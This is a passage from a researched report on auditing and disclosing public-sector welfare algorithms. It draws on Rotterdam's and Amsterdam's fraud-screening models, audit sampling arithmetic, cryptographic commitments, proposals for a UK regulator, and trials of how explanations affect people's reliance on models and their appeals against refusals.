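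*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how Lighthouse Reports obtained the model. Its first request produced the source code, the list of 315 inputs, performance reports and a handbook for data scientists. The model itself followed after about a year of negotiation. The city refused to share the training data on privacy grounds and sent a web page of charts instead. The journalists found the actual records of about 12,700 people, without names, in the page's code. The city said this should not have happened. The journalists kept the data under strict controls and decided to delete it after publication.

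To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the records, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. By the same method, people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to land there as those who spoke it well. When the journalists changed many facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. This last ratio is weaker evidence because changing many facts can create combinations that hardly exist in real life, such as a pensioner with a small child.

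The other documents were at least as damaging. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks had found irregularities in about 21% of recipients, so the model might have found them in about 32% of the people it picked. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to propose the model card, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than those figures support. The code included a script to test for bias, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

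Age was by far the most important input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative set would have had about 880. The journalists could see this only because the city made a mistake with the charts.

They never got the outcomes of the past investigations, so they could show which people the model flagged more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often.

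The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that six years passed between the introduction of Rotterdam's model and a full public account of it. By then the city had stopped using it. According to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The auditors could act while the model was still in use, and journalists later gave the public the details.

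### Amsterdam tests Smart Check and drops it

In 2019 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a system designed to take over caseworkers' first look at welfare applications and select which ones to investigate. It used an additive model with 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied at once.

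The city had already tested its first model on real applications, without affecting the applicants. The results show why a bias figure means little without an explanation of what it measures.

| Measure, first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
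| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures favour Dutch applicants, and the fourth favours other applicants. When groups differ in how often an investigation is warranted, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Staff then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, they did the reverse. The model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones. After the change, the rates were nearly equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew.

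The city also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do. They too were biased, but in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the consultation. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The city dropped age and some other inputs in response to the council's criticism, but in March 2022 the council asked it to stop the project. The council wrote that the intrusion was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No bias test could have resolved that objection. The city went ahead with the project.

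In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so the earlier bias had reversed. It was meant to reduce investigations but mostly led to more of them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

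openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a different account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, the journalists' version is better supported because they published the data behind it. But the city may have been right to call the evidence on bias inconclusive. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap of 22%. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, and its margin of error is

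1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 800 + 0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 800) ≈ 0.031

or about three points. With these invented rates, the gap could be chance. A larger pilot could have settled the question, but it would have exposed more people to a model that might discriminate.

A reader could not have learned any of this from the public register. The Algorithm Register's translated entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but the entry still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

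Data protection law barred the city from giving journalists at Lighthouse Reports the records of applicants in the pilot. The journalists instead sent code for their tests, and officials ran it on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust that the totals were genuine. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

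After the pilot, Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, which had failed the city's own bias test. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### How many files to open

An auditor who gets access to decision records can learn a lot from a modest sample. If she checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If p is the true error rate, the chance that all 300 files are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. She looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

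(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

For a quick estimate of the upper limit on the error rate, she can divide 3 by the number of clean files. The limit is about 3% for 100 clean files and about 0.1% for 3,000. If she finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 wrong decisions among 10,000 applications. Smaller groups could also have error rates above the overall limit. If 30% of applicants work shifts, the sample will contain about 90 of them, and finding no errors in 90 files only shows that their error rate is below about 3.3%. To lower that limit to 1%, she needs 300 files from shift workers.

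The calculation also holds only if she recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, finding none in 300 files puts the true rate below about 2%. She should test herself by having a colleague plant known errors among the files.

An outside inspector must draw the sample herself from a complete list, because an office that picks the files can pick ones without problems. If the office numbers its decisions in sequence, she can detect a missing file from the gap in the numbers. The sample should include unflagged applications, because any cases the model missed will be among them.

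### Four reasons for secrecy

Public bodies that refuse access usually cite trade secrets, privacy, security or gaming, and each can be a good reason to withhold something.

A supplier may lose business if competitors can copy its model, which is a reason to keep the model from them but not from a court. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's highest court let judges and data protection authorities see such trade secrets.

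Privacy is a strong reason not to publish case files. Even a summary can leak records when nobody checks the data behind it, as happened with Rotterdam's charts. In Amsterdam, the tests were run where the data was held and only totals were released, which is usually better than refusing access. Security can justify removing passwords and network details from published code, but it rarely justifies hiding what a score is based on.

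The risk of gaming depends on the input. An older Dutch project compared welfare recipients' water use with their declared living situation. Recipients who know that low water use suggests they don't live at their declared address can leave a tap running, but they can't as easily lower their age in the population register.

| Input | Can the applicant fake it? | What the office can publish |
|---|---|---|
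| Age, or benefits already received | No, the office has its own record | The input and its weight |
| Income in the tax record | Only by also deceiving the employer or the tax office | The input and usually its weight |
| Number of people in the household | Fairly easily, by not reporting one | The input, but not its weight |
| Water use at an address | Yes, cheaply | That the office uses such data, but not the level that triggers a check |

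An office can often name an input publicly even when the input is easy to fake. The Dutch government itself gave examples of SyRI's indicators, such as owning several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. This made it hard to argue that naming any indicator would ruin the system. An office that fears gaming should also ask why it relies on facts it cannot verify, since dishonest applicants may already be misreporting them.

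Giving an auditor confidential access is enough to answer questions about the system as a whole, such as how often it errs or whether it treats women worse than men. The auditor must be independent of both the office and the supplier, choose her own tests, and be free to publish her conclusions. Such access is not enough for an applicant who needs to correct the facts in her own case, and it does not settle political questions, such as whether speaking poor Dutch should count against a welfare recipient.

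### A fingerprint of the rule

An auditor who sees the model may not know whether it is the one that scored last year's applicants. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, proposes a way to check this without publishing the model's decision rule. The office publishes a fingerprint of the rule before using it and later proves that it applied that same rule.

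The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The office calculates

c = H(rule, r)

where H is the hash function and r is a long secret random number. Without r, an outsider who knew everything except the cutoff could compute the fingerprint for every cutoff from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The published c commits the office to the rule without revealing it.

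1. On 1 March, before any applications arrive, the office publishes c, which covers the model, its settings and the cutoff of 70.

2. For each application, it gives the applicant a similar fingerprint of her data, along with her score.

3. If she disputes the score, the office can show the rule, her data and both random numbers to an auditor. The auditor recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the earlier ones, and runs the model again.

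4. If nobody outside the office may see the rule, the office can produce a zero-knowledge proof instead. This is a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives a score of 74.

This establishes what Kroll and his co-authors call procedural regularity. The office fixed the rule before it knew who would apply and applied it unchanged to everyone whose score it can prove. An office that secretly lowered the cutoff in one neighbourhood would be caught.

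But an unfair rule, such as one that adds ten points for a foreign surname, would pass if the office applied it every time. The proof also doesn't show whether the applicant's data were correct. The office can prove further properties, for example that the rule never reads a surname, but the rule might still use another input that acts as a proxy for it. The proof covers how the score was calculated, but it can't cover how the caseworker uses that score.

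Publishing a fingerprint takes seconds, even for a large model. The time needed to make a zero-knowledge proof depends on the size of the calculation, and is short for a points table. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues needed about four minutes to prove how accurate a secret decision tree was on 5,000 cases. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, one proof for each of the welfare office's 300 refusal letters would take up to 75 hours of computing. Commercial models can be many times larger. If the supplier keeps the model on its own computers, only the supplier can make the proof.

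Most public bodies can therefore skip the fourth step. An auditor with confidential access can check the fingerprint and rerun 300 scores with ordinary software. Fingerprints of the test data are worth storing too. Amsterdam could have used them to check whether the data behind its unreproducible results had changed.

### Calls for a British regulator

In September 2026 two British bodies called for an independent authority with the power to make such checks. The campaign group Open Rights Group wants a watchdog that could block systems and require audits, according to its *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* and MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

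The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, followed on 14 September with *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. The committee wants one statutory body to take complaints, monitor risks, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the regulator could pull systems off the market. The committee also says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The government had two months to reply and had published no response by 17 November.

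The next day a second parliamentary committee reported similar gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists, among others, the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims. It mainly concerns the most advanced models, but a regulator with those powers could also use them on a welfare tool.

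Approval before use would have given SyRI the independent check it lacked. It probably would not have stopped Smart Check, which looked fair after reweighting and went wrong only when used on real applicants. A regulator would need to inspect a system again once it is in use, with a right to see its decision records.

The regulators who gave evidence to the joint committee in February 2026 warned that powers alone would not be enough, and asked for more money and closer cooperation. Basic audits need not be prohibitively expensive. Open Rights Group cites about 1,500 public contracts for AI. If 300 of them concern decisions about individuals and the regulator audits each one every three years, it would carry out 100 audits a year. If each audit involves checking 300 files and takes 100 hours, the total is 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time reviewers. The regulator would also need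 specialists to examine the models.

The previous government put more emphasis on private auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which means checking and vouching for AI systems. It values the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and forecasts growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall. Independent firms that check other companies' systems are still a fairly small part of the market. The roadmap included work towards professional standards for these firms and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

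Private firms could do much of the auditing, but they cannot demand files that a department or supplier refuses to show, and a firm that fails a client's system may lose the client. These problems matter even more if judges defer to audits, as Caputo proposes. A regulator could reduce both by choosing the firm, giving it the power to demand records, and publishing its report whatever the result.

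## Testing whether disclosure and explanation work

An auditor with access to the files can establish whether the welfare office's notices are accurate, but not whether applicants understand or act on them. Finding that out requires giving the notices to readers and seeing what they do. Researchers who study explanations rarely run such tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 (0.7%) that included a study with people.

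### Choosing what to measure

The office should begin by writing down what a disclosure is for, because each purpose needs its own measurement.

| Purpose | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers can predict the model | How close they come when they guess its score for new files | Caseworkers who have seen only past scores |
| Readers spot errors | Planted errors they catch, and sound decisions they wrongly challenge | Readers of the same cases without the explanation |
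| Officials decide better | Correct decisions on files with a known answer | The official alone, and the model alone |
| Wronged applicants appeal | Appeals by people the office wrongly refused, and by people it rightly refused | Applicants who get the present notice |

Without a comparison group, the office cannot tell what caused a change. If appeals rise from 30 to 45 after it rewrites its notice, the reason may be an advice centre that opened the same month. As with model updates, the office should also set the threshold for success before it sees the results.

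*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sorts trials by how they assign the versions being tested. In a parallel trial, each participant gets one version throughout, while in an interleaved trial, researchers randomly choose a version for each case. Choosing case by case works well for refusal notices, because few applicants receive two. It works less well for explanations on a caseworker's screen, because a caseworker who learns on Monday that address changes raise the score still knows it on Tuesday, when the screen shows no explanation. The office would do better to assign each caseworker to one version. Having the same people do each task without help and then with it is the weakest design, because a second look could improve their answers anyway.

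### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

Offices often test a notice by asking readers whether they found it helpful or trust it. A trial for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British finance, shows that this method can go badly wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 8,860 adults saw five invented credit applications and an algorithm's decision on each. Three of the decisions were mistaken refusals. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

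Each participant saw one of four randomly assigned types of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where they came from, and the average for past applicants. The fullest showed which facts the algorithm had used, how much they mattered, and the exact rule it had applied.

| Outcome | List of available data | Fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | 75% |
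| Caught a refusal based on a wrong entry | 92% | 92% |
| Caught a refusal that relied on a single fact | 77% | 59% |
| Caught a refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |
| Knew which fact mattered most | 67% | 85% |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 76% |

If the researchers had asked only about satisfaction, they would have chosen the explanation that made people worst at spotting wrongful refusals. They would have made the same mistake if they had relied on a quiz about which fact mattered most. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have hidden the errors, or that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. In one case the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000.

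Every group in the trial received some explanation, and participants were warned that the algorithm could make errors, so they were probably more alert than someone opening a refusal letter. The trial also counted a decision as "mistaken" when it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of missed payments. Even so, the result gives reason for caution about the welfare office's longer letter. The list of facts should help an applicant notice that a clerk entered one address twice. But the sentence about what would have kept her score below 70 might lead her to check the arithmetic instead of asking why moving house counts against her.

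### Officials who take advice from a model

Offices that put an official in charge of a model's advice usually assume that the two together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared results using Hedges' g, which is roughly

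g = (average with AI − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. If caseworkers average 70 points alone and 76 with a model, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.6.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as caseworkers do when they grant or refuse a claim. It also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same set-up, people alone detected 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

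Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The experiments varied widely, so their averages can't be used to predict what will happen in a particular office. A public body should therefore measure how accurate its model is alone as well as with an official, even if the law requires an official to decide. It may have good reasons to keep the official, but it should know whether the official makes the decisions more accurate.

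Being able to see how a model works doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions. The researchers varied only whether people could see the model's arithmetic and whether the model used two facts about each flat or eight.

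People who saw the arithmetic of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, but for ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-fact model whose arithmetic was hidden. The two-fact model seriously overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this arithmetic corrected the price less than people who could not. In the first experiment, people who could see the arithmetic also said they were more confident in the model.

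Too much information seems to have been the problem, because the difference essentially disappeared when the screen pointed out that a flat was unusual. People shown the arithmetic also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they had to give their own estimates first. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so caseworkers may behave differently. Still, the finding is another reason to ask caseworkers for their own judgement before they see the score. The welfare office's software could also flag unusual applications.

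### Making the advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why so many explanations fail. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. They measured

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions given

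In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Highlighting its route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the software turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also checked more when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

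The error in a wrongful refusal is seldom as easy to see as a line through a wall. But the office can make some facts nearly as easy to check, for example by showing the two address entries side by side. A link to the evidence may not be enough, since users of AI-Voyager rarely opened its sources. The result on payment also suggests that a caseworker with forty files and a speed target will check little, even when the explanation is good.

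Over-reliance should never be the only measure, because someone who rejects all advice scores zero, the best possible result. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who were made to think harder before relying on the AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones.

### Persuasion by language models

Most of these experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since included studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results.

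In this comparison, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such associations do not establish causes. Persuasion alone could produce this one, because when an AI is usually right, people can make better decisions by accepting more of its answers, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% of its correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones.

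correct decisions without explanations = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 66%

correct decisions with explanations = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 75%

Decision-makers make more correct decisions, but they are no better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, since the gap between how often they accept each is still 20 percentage points. They are more willing to agree with the AI, which leaves people whose cases it gets wrong worse off.

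*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found this effect in people who could not check a language model's answers. Visible reasoning and explanations written afterwards made them accept more of the answers, whether correct or not. Only a "dual" explanation, which presents both sides, helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The disability office could try this by having its model draft both a case for granting each claim and a case for refusing it.

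A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), had more favourable results. In it, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another. With a language model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The study is too small to settle much. In the FCA trial, confidence also rose but accuracy fell, so an office cannot use confidence as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

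### What the public says it would read

Before it introduced its register, the British government asked members of the public what they wanted to know. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes four weeks of online tasks and video discussions about algorithms in parking, policing and recruitment. Of the 36 people recruited, 32 finished. Hardly any had known that public bodies used algorithms. They wanted all the information to be available, but expected to look at it only if something went wrong. They settled on a short notice for the people affected and full details for anyone who wanted them, much like the two tiers of the British template.

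When asked what mattered most, 12 of the 32 participants chose simple information about decisions that affect them directly, and only three chose detailed information for experts and journalists. After helping to design a disclosure, some realised they would probably never read it and came to think that access for experts mattered more. BritainThinks expected published information to raise trust and understanding only slightly, because few people would know to look for it.

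This was a sensible way to design a disclosure, but it did not test whether the disclosure worked. The group was small, and its members were predicting their own behaviour.

The register has since grown to 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an account from spring 2026. The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, reports on its roadmap that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The roadmap describes this work as an analysis of published records and gives no findings. Such an analysis can measure sentence length, but finding out whether people understand the records requires testing readers. The Government Digital Service could give 250 people a record and another 250 the ordinary web page about the same public service, then ask both groups what the tool does, who makes the decision and how to challenge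 it.

### Whether lower trust is a failure

Some kinds of disclosure raise trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) ran experiments with two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, but the effects differed between the scenarios. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations raised trust again, but this time access mattered too.

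Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust. In 2025 the management scholars Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. The experiments covered people such as professors, analysts and managers, so the size of the effect on a benefits office is uncertain. But an office that hides its score to protect its reputation risks losing more trust if someone else reveals it.

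de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, recommend a limited form of transparency for public bodies that want people to accept their decisions. Officials would justify each decision and name who answers for it, without opening the whole process. They recall a comedy sketch in which a clerk tells a customer, "Computer says no." Turning the screen round to show an inscrutable algorithm would only make this more absurd. That is a fair point about the individual customer. But acceptance is a risky goal for a disclosure, because a well-written justification can win acceptance for a wrongful refusal.

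Lower trust is a failure only if the system deserved the trust. The office can test this by describing two systems to readers, one that wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants and one that wrongly refuses 30%. The trust scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Notice | Trust in the accurate system | Trust in the inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 60 | 60 |
| Informative | 70 | 40 |
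| Reassuring | 75 | 75 |
| Off-putting | 45 | 45 |

The informative notice lowers average trust from 60 to 55, but it is the only one that helps readers tell the systems apart. The reassuring notice would rank first if trust were the only measure. The off-putting notice fails because it lowers trust in the good system without warning anyone about the bad one, and it might discourage eligible people from applying. One man in the BritainThinks study lowered his trust score for algorithms in recruitment from two out of ten to one, but by the end he was very likely to look up how such a system worked, which is a good result if the purpose of disclosure is scrutiny.

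### A trial of two refusal notices

Public bodies have run randomised trials on real cases. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026), Swiss officials entered each refugee case into a program that randomly assigned it either an algorithm's recommendation or the usual kind. Officials had already checked that the case was eligible, so they could not choose which cases got the algorithm. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) describes a larger trial in an American unemployment scheme. Each week the state randomly selected up to about 150 new claimants and sent them a letter requiring them to meet a job coach. The trial compared 11,700 selected claimants with 11,849 others.

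The welfare office could use the same method to compare its present notice with a longer one. Suppose the present notice meets the legal minimum by stating the missing document, the deadline and how to appeal. The longer one adds the score, the facts behind it and a request that the applicant check them. Both give the same deadline and ways to respond, so any difference in results comes from the explanation.

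1. The caseworker makes his decision and signs it off before the software draws lots for the notice. He therefore cannot treat the two groups differently.

2. The office counts any challenge before the deadline as an appeal, including a late payslip or a request to correct an address. It keeps everyone in the count, even people who never open the letter. The FCA similarly kept participants who dropped out and treated their missing answers as wrong.

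3. After the deadline, caseworkers who do not know the score, the notice or whether the applicant appealed re-examine every refusal and ask for any missing document. The office then pays everyone it wrongly refused, with arrears.

The third step is expensive but essential. If the office wrongly refuses 100 people and only 20 appeal, its appeal records will show at most 20 of those mistakes.

The number of wrongly refused applicants needed for each notice is roughly

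n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrongly refused people expected to appeal under each notice, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, the office needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 79 wrongly refused people for each notice. If 100 of its 300 refusals a year are wrong, reaching the total of 158 takes about 19 months. The office could run the trial for two years, or join with two similar offices and finish in eight months. Either way, each notice would go to about 100 people wrongly refused and 200 rightly refused.

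Before starting, the office decides to adopt the longer notice if three conditions hold. The appeal rate among wrongly refused applicants must rise by at least ten percentage points, the margin of error around that rise must exclude zero, and among rightly refused applicants, their appeal rate must rise by no more than ten points. The table gives four possible results for the longer notice.

| Notice and result | Wrongly refused who appeal (of 100) | Rightly refused who appeal (of 200) | Appeals that are justified | Notice favoured |
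|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present notice | 20 | 20 | 50% | |
| Longer notice helps the right people | 40 | 24 | 63% | Longer |
| Longer notice changes little | 24 | 20 | 55% | Neither |
| Longer notice puts people off | 8 | 8 | 50% | Present |
| Longer notice prompts everyone to appeal | 40 | 80 | 33% | Present, under the office's rule |

In the first of these results, the appeal rate among wrongly refused applicants rises by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12. If it rises by only four points, with a margin of about 11, the trial has not ruled out a useful gain, and the office should collect more cases or improve the notice.

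If the longer notice puts people off, total appeals fall from 40 to 16, and 12 fewer of the people wrongly refused challenge the decision. An office that judged the notices by the workload they create would see this as an improvement. The share of appeals that are justified would not reveal the problem either, because it stays at 50%.

The last result is the hardest to judge. The longer notice leads 20 more wrongly refused people to appeal, but also 60 more whose refusals were correct. If each unfounded appeal takes three hours, the office spends 180 extra hours on them, or nine for each additional wrongly refused person who appeals. Under its rule, the office would keep the present notice, but a welfare adviser could reasonably argue that giving someone back their rent money is worth nine hours of work. The office should debate the rule with applicants' representatives before the trial,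 while nobody knows which notice it will favour.
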